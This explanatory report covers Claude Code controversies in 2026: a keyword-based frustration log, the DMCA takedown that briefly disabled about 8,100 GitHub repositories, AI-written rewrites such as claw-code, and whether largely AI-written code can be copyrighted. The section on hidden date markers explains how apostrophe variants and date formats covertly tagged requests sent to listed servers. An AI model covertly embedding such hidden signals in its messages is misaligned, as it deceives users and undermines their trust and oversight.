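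Many readers found it funny that a company selling language models used such a crude method. alex000kim agreed it was ironic but defended the choice as faster and cheaper than asking a model. He told Scientific American that the log was a "product health metric", which could show whether users were becoming more frustrated from one release to the next.

The method makes obvious mistakes. Because "awful" was on the list, it would count a user as frustrated for calmly asking Claude to rename a function with an awful name, but not for politely asking for the same fix six times. Such errors should affect each release about equally, so they matter less if Anthropic only compares releases, but they would matter much more if it used the log to judge individual users.

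Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question" from how simple the detector is. She was concerned that a company could collect a signal for one purpose and later use it for another that users did not expect. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In his reply, Cherny explained the purpose of the log but not how long Anthropic keeps it or whether the company can link an entry to an account.

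The log added a label that makes frustrated users easier to count, and potentially easier to find. Anthropic already received the words themselves, since users' prompts go to its servers anyway. Schmalbach shows that Claude Code has a setting that turns off telemetry, the usage data a program sends to its maker. That should stop the log too, though users who did not know about the log had less reason to look for the setting.

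### Hidden markers in the date

On June 30, 2026, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reported that Claude Code was secretly marking some requests. According to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026), the user had been searching version 2.1.196 for a way to restore a disabled feature. Another developer, Thereallo, independently published the same finding that day in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

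Both developers found the markers by taking apart the public program, not by reading the leaked source. ifeng's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) reports that the markers first appeared in version 2.1.91, released on April 2, two days after the leak.

Claude Code could hide information in the sentence that tells Claude the date, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It also chose among four similar-looking apostrophes, depending on the server that received the request.

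| Server's address | Apostrophe in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
| On a list of domains | Right single quotation mark |
| Contains the name of a Chinese AI company or service | Modifier letter apostrophe |
| Matches both | Modifier letter prime |

Four kinds of apostrophe and two date formats gave eight combinations. The list had 147 entries, including Baidu, ByteDance and many services that resell access to Claude. One entry, "cn", covered every address ending in .cn. Anthropic had scrambled the lists in the program, so a simple text search would not find the names.

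These checks ran only if the user had set Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's. Most users had not, so their requests carried no marker. Someone in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's address through a VPN would not have triggered the checks, despite headlines about code that detected Chinese users. A company outside China that used its own intermediate server would normally have sent the ordinary sentence too, unless the server's address matched one of the lists.

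Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had good reason to look for resellers and distillation but objected to the secrecy. The company could have sent the information in a labelled field and described it in the release notes. Developers have to trust a program that can read their files and run commands, and a hidden signal makes its maker's other privacy promises harder to believe.

Resellers would remove a labelled field, which is probably why Anthropic hid the information in a sentence they would pass on unchanged. But Thereallo points out that a serious adversary could easily defeat the hidden version too, so it was most likely to catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups.

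### Anthropic's explanation and China's warning

Thariq Shihipar, the Claude Code engineer who had defended the block on OpenCode, responded on X within a day. He said the markers were an experiment begun in March to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation. His team had since introduced stronger measures, he said, and had been planning to remove the markers for some time. They would be gone in the next release, on July 1 or 2 depending on the time zone.

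His March date is earlier than the first version in which developers found the markers, perhaps because he was counting from the start of development. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, observed that Anthropic had neither disputed the technical details nor explained why it kept the markers secret. The code remained in place until two developers exposed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have removed it soon anyway.

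The discovery came during a wave of account bans in China. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *Claude Code*, called the markers far sneakier than the tracking that users had found in Anthropic's ban emails. Its writer had just lost one of two Max subscriptions.

On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, according to The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). The database told users to uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the flagged code, and urged organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that the database said the program could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers"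 to Anthropic without their consent.

"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, and the code that Thereallo published does not provide one. It sent information out, and the only information about location was whether the computer used one of two Chinese time zones. The markers did not contain a name or account number, although Claude Code could put the user's email address in the same part of the context. The database's claim about consent was better supported, since Anthropic had not told users about the markers.

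Alibaba had already told employees that it would ban Claude Code from July 10, according to sources cited by CBS News. The sources attributed the ban to security concerns, but Anthropic had accused Alibaba-linked operators of distillation only weeks earlier, so the ban may also have been part of that dispute.

Anthropic responded to the warning that users in China had never had permission to use Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). The company does bar access from China, but the markers could also affect authorised customers elsewhere whose servers matched the lists, and Anthropic had not told them about the markers either.

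## The GitHub takedowns of March 31 and April 1, 2026

Anthropic could withdraw its own package from npm, but other people controlled the copies on GitHub. To get those removed, Anthropic sent GitHub a DMCA takedown notice, as it had in 2025, for one copy of the leaked source, nirholas/claude-code, and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories in response, including forks of Anthropic's public repository that held no leaked code. Anthropic then withdrew its claim against all but 97 of the repositories.

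### From notice to restoration

A single claim of copyright infringement can cost up to $150,000 in damages, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, so a site that stores files for millions of people could face ruinous claims over what they upload. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* says that Congress passed the DMCA in 1998 partly to prevent this. Under the law's safe harbour, hosts don't have to pay for their users' infringements if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice.

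Section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets out what a takedown notice must contain. The sender must sign it, identify the copyrighted work, give the host enough information to find the material, and declare a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law allows the use. Under the statute, the penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be acting for the copyright owner. In its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, GitHub also asks senders to swear, under the same penalty, that all the information in the notice is accurate.

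GitHub checks that a takedown notice is complete but does not judge whether the claim is valid. If the copyright owner objects only to certain files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to change or delete them. If the owner claims that a whole repository infringes, GitHub disables it without that delay. PiunikaWeb reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this broader claim about the leaked copy.

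A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must include the user's name, address and telephone number, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host passes the counter-notice to the copyright owner and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the owner sues first. A developer who filed one on April 1, 2026 would have waited until at least April 15, even if the mistake was obvious.

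Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes, or that a host removed it by mistake, is also liable under the law for the resulting damages, including legal fees. A user can therefore sue over a false takedown notice, and a copyright owner can sue over a false counter-notice.

Hosts have little reason to resist a doubtful notice. If they ignore it and the claim is valid, they may lose the safe harbour. If they comply in good faith, tell the user and handle any counter-notice properly, the law also protects them from the user's claims.

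### GitHub's rule for fork networks

A repository and all its forks form a fork network, but each fork has its own owner, who may have changed it completely. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and report each fork separately. If they left any out, GitHub would split the network and leave those forks online.

That rule works badly when a repository is spreading quickly. If people are making 200 new forks an hour, a list of infringing copies will be out of date before anyone at GitHub reads it. GitHub therefore makes two exceptions. The first is that if the owner listed every fork that existed when they sent the notice, GitHub can also disable forks created before it processes the notice.

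The other exception applies to networks of more than 100 repositories, which would be hard to review in full. The owner can review a representative sample and swear that most or all of the forks infringe as much as the parent does. GitHub may then disable the entire network, including forks nobody has reviewed. GitHub explains in the README of its public collection of takedown notices that it relies on the owner's sample and records at the top of the notice how many repositories it disabled.

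GitHub says it handles DMCA claims with the aim of "limiting disruption for legitimate projects". The large-network exception puts that aim at risk, because its accuracy depends on a sample chosen by the party requesting the takedown. Under its policy, GitHub "may consider" disabling a whole network, so it is free to refuse.

Anthropic had used this exception before, in a notice it submitted after the February 2025 leak (Anthropic, 2025). GitHub had asked for changes to an earlier version of that notice, so the company already had some experience with GitHub's requirements. The forks Anthropic listed in 2025 made up more than 40% of the network that GitHub disabled, compared with just over 1% in 2026.

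### How the notice reached unrelated forks

PiunikaWeb reports that Anthropic again claimed most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent repository. GitHub applied the notice to what it called the "entire network of 8.1K repositories", as quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, an extract from a PCMag report.

Developers who had forked only Anthropic's public repository, anthropics/claude-code, then found that their forks were gone too. The likeliest explanation is that nirholas/claude-code belonged to the same network. This would have happened if its owner had first forked the public repository and then uploaded the leaked source to that fork. The name also fits, because a fork keeps its parent's name unless the user changes it. On this explanation, a small part of the network would have looked like this:

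```
anthropics/claude-code        Anthropic's public repository
├── Theo's fork               an edited skill
├── Daniel San's fork         skills, examples and documentation
└── nirholas/claude-code      the leaked source
    ├── a fork                the leaked source
    └── another fork          the leaked source
```

Someone who checked only the forks made from nirholas/claude-code would have found the leaked source almost every time. Those forks would have fairly represented that branch, but not the thousands of forks elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's lawyer may well have been thinking only of that branch, since the sentence GitHub supplies refers to the forks of "the parent repository" and does not mention a larger network.

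GitHub could presumably have disabled nirholas/claude-code and its forks without disabling the rest of the network, since it had described splitting networks as early as 2014. Its reviewers could also have noticed that the network included forks of a repository that Anthropic had published. But GitHub's policy leaves it to the copyright owner to investigate forks, and responding quickly to a rapidly spreading leak left little time to double-check.

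### The developers affected

Danila Poyarkov wrote on X that he had received a takedown for forking Anthropic's public repository. Daniel San received a similar email from GitHub about a fork that contained only skills, examples and documentation from that repository. The best-known developer affected was Theo, whose fork contained only a proposed edit to a skill.

These developers could not have fixed the problem by deleting infringing files, because they had none. Their formal remedy was a counter-notice, which would have required them to give Anthropic their contact details and risk a lawsuit to recover a copy of something Anthropic had made public. Many people would not think a fork was worth that, especially if they could make a new one in seconds.

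A takedown can also embarrass the people it affects. GitHub replaces a disabled repository with a link to the notice, so visitors see an accusation of copyright infringement. GitHub cautions in its README that a published notice does not mean the user did anything wrong, but visitors may not read that. GitHub's policy also allows it to close the accounts of repeat infringers.

Boris Cherny acknowledged the mistake in a reply that PiunikaWeb added to its report on April 2. "This was not intentional, we've been working with GitHub to fix it," he wrote, adding that things should be better now. He did not explain in the reply how Anthropic had chosen its sample of forks.

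Anthropic narrowed its claim to nirholas/claude-code and 96 individually listed forks, together about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Jenkins (2026) writes in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that this happened within hours and allowed GitHub to reinstate the rest. The retraction was far quicker for the other developers than a counter-notice, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to correct the mistake. A public complaint from a developer with a large following probably helped.

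### What the figure of 8,100 means

GitHub restored almost all of the 8,100 repositories it took down, many of which had never held the leaked source. Many accounts of the leak wrongly state that Anthropic had about 8,000 copies of its code removed. GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code*, for example, describes the forced removal of "more than 8,000 copies and adaptations".

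Others confused the number of repositories with the number of notices. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* refers to 8,100 takedown requests, and Jenkins makes the same mistake in her title, although her article later gives 8,100 as the number of repositories that GitHub temporarily disabled. GitHub processed only 2,661 takedown notices in all of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, so 8,100 notices from Anthropic would have been about three times that year's total in a day or two.

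The same report shows that large takedowns are not unusual on GitHub. The 2,661 notices in 2025 affected 47,228 repositories, an average of nearly 18 each. August and November each accounted for more than 11,000 repositories, together almost half the total, which TorrentFreak attributes to a few complaints against projects with many forks. Anthropic's notice affected about a sixth as many repositories as all the 2025 notices combined, though most were affected only briefly.

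Nobody has published how many of the 8,100 repositories contained the leaked source. There may have been more than the 97 that Anthropic still wanted removed, because people could have forked nirholas/claude-code after Anthropic drew up its list. The retraction would have restored those copies along with the forks that did not contain the source.

The leaked source had also spread well beyond this network. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, reports that people had forked the code more than 41,500 times on GitHub by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. If that figure is even roughly right, most of the forks were outside this network of 8,100 repositories, in other networks that the notice did not affect.

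### Orosz's charge of abuse

Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the incident DMCA abuse. According to PiunikaWeb, he wrote that sending a takedown notice about something that does not infringe copyright is "neither OK, nor legal".

This overstates the law. A mistaken notice is not illegal in itself. Section 512 makes the sender of a false claim liable only if the sender knew it was false, the falsehood was material, and the host's reliance on it harmed someone.

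Anthropic's claim that all or most of the forks infringed was probably false for the network as a whole. Anthropic withdrew it for nearly 99% of the repositories within hours. The accounts of Poyarkov, San and Theo show that at least some of the restored repositories did not infringe, though the retraction doesn't prove this for all of them. The claim was also clearly material, since under its own rules GitHub could not otherwise have disabled forks that Anthropic had not listed.

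It is much harder to prove that Anthropic knew its claim was false. The federal appeals court that covers California, where both companies are based, held in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004) that a copyright owner is not liable for an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one. Cherny said the takedowns were unintentional, and Anthropic had no obvious motive to remove forks of a repository it wanted developers to use. If its lawyer thought the network consisted only of copies of nirholas/claude-code, the claim was careless but not knowingly false.

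The charge would be stronger if the lawyer had not reviewed a representative number of forks. The sworn sentence refers to forks the sender has personally reviewed, so a sender who signed it without that review would be making a false statement about their own actions. No public evidence shows that this happened. A court could order Anthropic to disclose how it prepared the notice, but only if somebody sued.

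The harm was also small, since most of the affected developers lost access to a fork briefly and could still download the public repository. A successful claimant could recover legal fees, but would first have to pay for a case that depended on what Anthropic's lawyer knew.

Orosz had a stronger case when he said that the takedowns were not OK. In its guide, GitHub asks copyright owners to investigate thoroughly, consult a lawyer and consider contacting the user before they send a notice. Anthropic had used the large-network exception a year earlier and knew that it had a public repository with many forks. It should have checked whether the two networks overlapped before swearing to a claim about most of the forks.

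Jenkins places more of the blame on the law, which lets owners remove material without showing a court any evidence. She mentions that developers have proposed making senders of takedown notices pay a refundable deposit. This might discourage careless notices, but it would matter little to a company of Anthropic's size unless the deposit rose with the number of repositories affected. It would be simpler for GitHub to show the sender the full network before accepting a claim about it.

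### After the retraction

No counter-notice or lawsuit over the takedown appears to have become public by December 2026. GitHub publishes counter-notices, so one would probably have attracted attention. Developers with legitimate forks no longer needed to file a counter-notice once GitHub restored their repositories.

The owners of the 97 repositories still in the claim had more to lose. To contest the removal, each would have had to swear that GitHub had taken down a copy of the leaked source by mistake, and risk being sued by Anthropic. They might have argued that Anthropic had no valid copyright in code written largely by AI, but that defense would have been expensive, and the file was available elsewhere.

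PiunikaWeb reported that by April 1 direct copies had become harder to find on GitHub. Rewrites in other programming languages stayed online, and Jenkins noted on April 30 that the best known, claw-code, was still there.

The takedown had no effect on copies outside GitHub. A copyright owner has to send a separate notice to each host, and a host outside the United States may have little reason to comply with an American procedure. According to wshoffner.dev, people had also archived the source on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices. Such platforms can spread a file across many users' computers, so there may be no single company that can delete it.

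Anthropic also had no practical way to recover copies that people had already downloaded. Studies of the source by Liu and colleagues and by Barbaste and colleagues appeared after the takedown.

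## Rewrites of the leaked code and the clean-room question

Anthropic's takedown notice targeted copies of its own TypeScript files, not programs that other people wrote after studying those files. The best known of these programs, claw-code, appeared within hours of the leak and soon became one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

### A rewrite before sunrise

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer at an AI startup, was already known as a heavy user of Claude Code. Ten days before the leak, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had used 25 billion tokens in a year. In the README for his rewrite, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), Jin recalls waking at 4 am on March 31 to a phone full of notifications. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him for having the code on his machine. He ported Claude Code's core features to Python and published the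 result before sunrise.

Jin used oh-my-codex, a tool that coordinates several runs of OpenAI's Codex. In one mode, agents reviewed the work in parallel, and in another, an agent worked in a loop until its checks passed. Jin writes that this process covered everything from "reading the original harness structure" to producing Python code with tests, so the agents that wrote the Python had apparently read the leaked source too.

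The resulting files listed Claude Code's commands and tools, and the main program printed a summary of the port's progress, but it was not yet a coding agent. According to the README, the project also mirrored the original's top-level files and the names of its main parts, but could not yet replace it.

The repository also appears to have held the leaked source at first. Jin admits that he "originally studied the exposed codebase". He writes that after thinking about the legal and ethical questions, he no longer wanted the "exposed snapshot" to be the main source tree, and he removed it from the tracked files. The README still included a command for comparing the port with a local copy of the original.

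### Star counts and the record

GitHub users star projects to bookmark them. ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) and Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) recorded claw-code's star count on three dates, and AkitaOnRails recorded it on a fourth.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | About 39,900 | ghtrends |
| April 2 | 142,829 | AkitaOnRails |
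| May 19 | About 191,900 | Star History |
| June 11 | 193,624 | ghtrends |

Some of the early stars may have been for the leaked source and not the rewrite.

According to its README, claw-code was the fastest repository ever to pass 50,000 stars, in two hours, and the project later claimed the record for 100,000. Jenkins, heise online and Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) went further and stated as fact that it was the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. AkitaOnRails tried to confirm the 50,000-star record but could not. On GitHub's own blog, Cochran's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives the broader title to OpenClaw, an AI agent with a similar name. Claw-code could still have reached a particular milestone faster, but the evidence for that comes from the project itself.

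### From Python to Rust

Jin and his collaborators soon moved to Rust, a language that produces faster programs. A later version of the README, also titled *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), credits the entire Rust port to an AI agent called Sisyphus. The port had the main parts of a working harness, including tools, plugins, saved sessions and compaction. According to Jenkins, Jin said that free credit from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had "greatly helped" with the rewrite.

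The repository was then locked during a transfer of ownership while work continued in a second repository, according to a notice on UltraWorkers' *claw-code*. After the repository reopened, its code was 96.2% Rust, according to a copy of UltraWorkers' *claw code*.

By June, developers were still fixing bugs and security problems in claw-code. According to ghtrends, the README now described it as closer to a public exhibit than a product and directed people with real work to do to two related harnesses, which had 889 and 511 stars. As of December 2026, there appear to be no reports that GitHub or the owners had taken claw-code down, though the last dated record of activity is from June.

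### What copyright protects in a program

US copyright law protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. The statute also excludes any procedure, process, system, or method of operation. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court considered a book that explained a method of bookkeeping and included blank ledger forms. Another author published similar forms, and the Court ruled for him because nobody could use the method without them.

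Software is harder to divide in this way because almost every line exists to make something work. Copying lines of code can clearly infringe copyright, but so can copying a program's detailed structure in different code.

Changing the programming language is therefore not a defence in itself. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* compares it with translating a novel, which requires permission even though none of the original words remain. The statute lists translations among the "derivative works" that the copyright owner controls. *New Software from Old* also argues that replacing a program piece by piece is likely to infringe, even when none of the old code is left. The comparison with a novel has limits because a novel, unlike a program, has no function that could be carried over without its expression.

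### The Altai case and its three-step test

The leading case on rewritten software began when a programmer named Arney stole source code from Computer Associates as he left for a rival, Altai, in 1984. The code was for ADAPTER, a component that let Computer Associates' job-scheduling program for IBM mainframes run on different operating systems. Arney copied it into a new component at Altai, and the copied code made up about 30% of that component. Altai learned of this only when Computer Associates sued.

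Altai locked Arney's copy away and kept him out of the rewrite. Eight programmers who had not worked on the first version wrote the second from a description of the services it had to provide. They took about six months. Altai had to pay $364,444 over the first version, but the federal appeals court in New York held that the second did not infringe. Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, the court's opinion, set out three steps for comparing the structure of two programs:

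1. Abstraction: the court breaks the original program into levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level, it removes ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictate, and anything in the public domain.
3. Comparison: it compares whatever is left with the program accused of copying.

Claude Code's five steps for shortening the context show how this might work. In the table, Anthropic is assumed to have a valid copyright in code written largely by AI.

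| Level | In Claude Code | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fit a long conversation into the context window | No |
| Method | Make small cuts first and summarise only if they are not enough | No |
| Arrangement | Five particular steps in a fixed order | Probably not |
| Detailed design | The division into functions and the data they exchange | Perhaps in part |
| Text | The code, the comments and the wording of the summary prompt | Mostly yes |

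Efficiency explains most of the arrangement. Summarising requires another model call and loses detail, so an engineer would naturally leave it until last. The size of the context window and the price of cached text are external constraints. Other coding agents also commonly summarise near the context limit.

Anthropic could reply that it didn't have to use these five steps, since Gemini CLI uses a different scheme. An earlier appeals court decision, *Whelan v. Jaslow*, would have helped Anthropic, because it treated a program's overall purpose as its only idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. Walker rejected this approach as too broad, because each part of a program can contain its own idea.

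Under the Altai test, a developer who translated Anthropic's functions one by one or copied the summary prompt would probably infringe, but one who learned the method and wrote new functions for it probably would not. Claw-code's README says only that the Rust version includes compaction, so a court would have to compare the two programs' code.

The outcome would be hard to predict. Walker quotes an earlier judge, Learned Hand, on the line between idea and expression: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary". Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, argued that the Altai opinion failed to establish a coherent doctrine. The opinion does not bind courts in California, where Anthropic is based, although the appeals court there endorsed a similar way of dissecting programs two months before Altai.

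### How a clean room works

Companies that cloned the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer, used a stricter procedure than Altai's. IBM had printed the source code in a technical manual, so a rival's programmers could easily have read it. As Digital Law Online describes it, one team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer usually checks that the specification contains none of the original's protected expression. A second team, which has never seen the source, writes the new program from the specification alone. According to LinuxInsider, companies sometimes also review the second team's questions before the first team answers them.

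The separation guards against unconscious copying. A court found that George Harrison infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" by writing "My Sweet Lord", though he may not have realised he was copying a song he had heard years before. Programmers who have never seen the original code cannot copy it unconsciously, so any similarities must come from the shared function or from chance.

A clean room is a way to produce evidence, but the law does not require one. The Altai court assumed that the company still had access to ADAPTER but ruled in its favor because the remaining similarities were not protected.

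### Where the AI rewrites depart from it

The README calls claw-code a "clean-room Python rewrite", but Jin had read the source, and apparently the agents that wrote the Python had too. No one is known to have written a specification for a separate team to work from. The project then checked its progress against the original code, which a clean-room team is not allowed to see. AkitaOnRails called the result an "inspired reimplementation".

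The later README uses "cleanroom" in a different sense, describing "cleanroom passes" as "naming/branding cleanup, QA, and release validation". Removing a name afterwards does not show that the code was written independently. A person or an agent seems to have replaced "Claude Code" with "Claw Code" throughout the text. As a result, the README's quotation from the Wall Street Journal said that Jin had used 25 billion "Claw Code" tokens the year before claw-code existed.

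*CLAURST*, a Rust program by the developer Kuberwastaken, came closer to a clean-room rewrite. According to its README, one AI agent read the leaked source and wrote a specification, and a separate agent then wrote the program from it without consulting the original. This could work better than separating two people, because a model that starts with an empty context window has no memory of what another run has read. Jenkins quotes the view that such a separation is "architectural, not cognitive".

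The weak point in the clean-room claim is the specification, which the README calls "exhaustive" and says covered architecture, data flows and system designs. If the specification described Anthropic's structure closely enough, the second agent could have reproduced protected expression without seeing the source. The README mentions no legal review. Kuberwastaken, who ran the project, had also written a detailed analysis of the leaked code and so was not isolated from it.

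*CLAURST* cites "Phoenix Technologies v. IBM (1984)" as a precedent, but there seems to have been no such lawsuit. Phoenix did build a compatible BIOS in a clean room, but that was an engineering project, not a court ruling.

AkitaOnRails relays a safer suggestion to have an AI rebuild the program from its documentation and observable behaviour, which would not require the leaked code.

### Was claw-code lawful?

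The best argument for claw-code is that it took methods and general architecture, which anyone may use. Its creators say it contains no proprietary Anthropic code and that independent audits confirm this. An audit can rule out copied lines, but it is weak evidence against copied structure unless the auditors also compared the two designs. The sparse Python version is the easiest to defend, since names and lists of tools contain little protectable expression.

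Jin could also claim fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Jenkins points to cases involving Sega and Sony, in which courts allowed companies to copy programs to learn how to make compatible products. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse part of a programming interface so that developers could apply skills they already had.

These cases fit claw-code poorly. A harness can connect to Claude through Anthropic's documented API, as OpenCode did before the leak, so compatibility did not require the leaked source. Claw-code also serves the same purpose as Claude Code and could take customers from it. Jenkins doubts that claw-code is different enough to count as transformative after the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which gave more weight to whether a copy serves the same purpose as the original.

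Jenkins also suggests that claw-code is a derivative work because it probably lacks originality. But originality bears on whether claw-code qualifies for its own copyright, which is a separate question from whether it took protected expression from Anthropic.

Whether the code infringes copyright probably depends on the version. If Jin published the leaked snapshot, that was very likely infringement, and deleting the snapshot later would not undo the infringement. The Python inventory was probably lawful or close to it. The Rust program's legality is uncertain because it does much more than the inventory and its developers had the original available as a guide. Jenkins calls the question "legally untested".

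### Anthropic's response to claw-code

As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have sent a takedown notice against claw-code or sued its developers. The company has not publicly explained why.

Removing the snapshot had taken away the easiest target. To act against the rest, Anthropic would have had to argue over the code's structure, where the law is least certain, and a defendant would probably have challenged Anthropic's copyright in AI-written code. A lawsuit also offered little practical benefit, since OpenAI and Google already gave away comparable harnesses. Anthropic could still sue later, because US law generally gives a copyright owner three years to do so.

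## Whether source code written largely by AI can be copyrighted

Anthropic claimed copyright in Claude Code when it sent its takedown notices. US copyright covers only work authored by humans, and Anthropic's staff had been saying publicly for months that Claude wrote the program.

### How much of the program Claude wrote

Boris Cherny gave the most detailed figures. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on December 27, 2025, he counted 259 pull requests in 30 days that added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. He said Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written "every single line". In a later post he said Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code and that he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026) quotes that post and a similar statement by Mike Krieger,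 Anthropic's chief product officer. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it.

Anthropic's official estimates were lower. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the code across the company. For Claude Code itself, the usual figure is about 90%. wshoffner.dev describes this as code written "by" Claude Code, while Jenkins quotes it as code written "with" Claude Code, which could include work that an engineer directed closely. Fortune (2026) reports that Cherny raised the figure to 100% in June, after the leak.

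Anthropic has not explained how it calculated these percentages. The 90% could be a share of the lines in the current program, of the lines added in a recent month, or of the commits in which Claude took part. These measures can differ widely, since Cherny added 40,000 lines in a month when the program grew by only 2,000. Some of the lines he removed may have been ones Claude had written two weeks earlier. This turnover would also have removed older code that people had typed. Cherny said in an interview that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier.

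The percentages also measure how much of the text Claude produced, regardless of how closely a person directed it. An engineer who typed "fix the login bug" and one who dictated a function line by line could both say that Claude had written 100% of their code, but only the second would have a good claim to be its author.

No audited figure exists for the share of Claude Code written by AI. In *SDAD*, a report on software development with AI agents, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) declined to treat press coverage as a calibrated measure of AI authorship. The share can't be worked out from the leaked files either, because they came without the history of changes. If the 90% estimate describes the leaked source, people wrote roughly 51,000 of its 512,000 lines.

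### The human authorship rule

The leading US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, began when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in an image, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its only author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. Millett (2025), writing for the court, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Among other reasons, the statute bases the length of copyright on the author's lifetime and passes certain rights to a surviving spouse or children, which makes no sense for a machine.

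Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but the court did not consider this argument because he had waived it. Millett added that the rule allows copyright in work made with the help of AI if the author is a person. The court declined to say how much an AI system may contribute to a person's work (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025). The decision would therefore defeat a copyright claim by Anthropic only if the company named Claude as the sole author, which it has no reason to do.

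Companies normally own their employees' code because the law treats the employer as the author of work made for hire. According to Millett, this rule transfers rights that begin with a human creator. Anthropic can use it to own what its engineers authored with Claude's help, but it cannot gain rights to Claude's own contribution by treating Claude as an employee.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026. The law firm Knobbe Martens wrote that this "essentially applies this principle nationwide". That goes too far, because a refusal to hear a case does not bind other courts. The appeals court for California set its own precedent in 1997, when it required some element of human creativity in a case about a book whose followers attributed it to divine beings.

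In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect AI-generated material only where a person has determined enough of its expression (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). The Office also concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control. It compared repeated prompting to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over each one.

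The report is influential but does not bind the courts. Lee (2026) argues in *Vibe Coding Authorship* that the Office's restrictive view has sharply reduced the availability and scope of copyright in software.

### Allen's 624 prompts

A pending case tests the Copyright Office's view of prompts. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He entered at least 624 prompts, then edited the chosen image in Photoshop. The Office offered to register his edits if he gave up any claim to the image Midjourney generated. He refused and sued in September 2024.

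The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still open on July 7, and no decision appears to have followed by December. No US court appears to have ruled on who, if anyone, is the author of AI-written code either. Even a decision against Allen might rest only on his refusal to exclude the generated material.

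The US Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites twelve quite different pitchers that Midjourney produced from a single prompt, "celadon owl pitcher". Midjourney, not the user, determined the shape, the shade of green and the owl's eyes. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic because if an engineer asks Claude twice for the same function, the names, layout and comments will usually differ, and those are the details copyright protects.

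A footnote in the same brief helps Anthropic. The Office says the case does not concern newer models that let users edit an image step by step, and that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts influenced the 624th. Claude Code works on existing files, so an engineer can have Claude split one function in two and leave the others unchanged. Each instruction builds on the last result, which gives the engineer far more control than Allen had.

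However, controlling what a program does is not enough to make someone its author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers what tasks some software should perform and how it should sort data. The federal appeals court for California held that she was not an author, because she had only described the program her employer wanted. An engineer who gives Claude a list of requirements is in much the same position, except that the programmers in *S.O.S.* were human and could be authors themselves.

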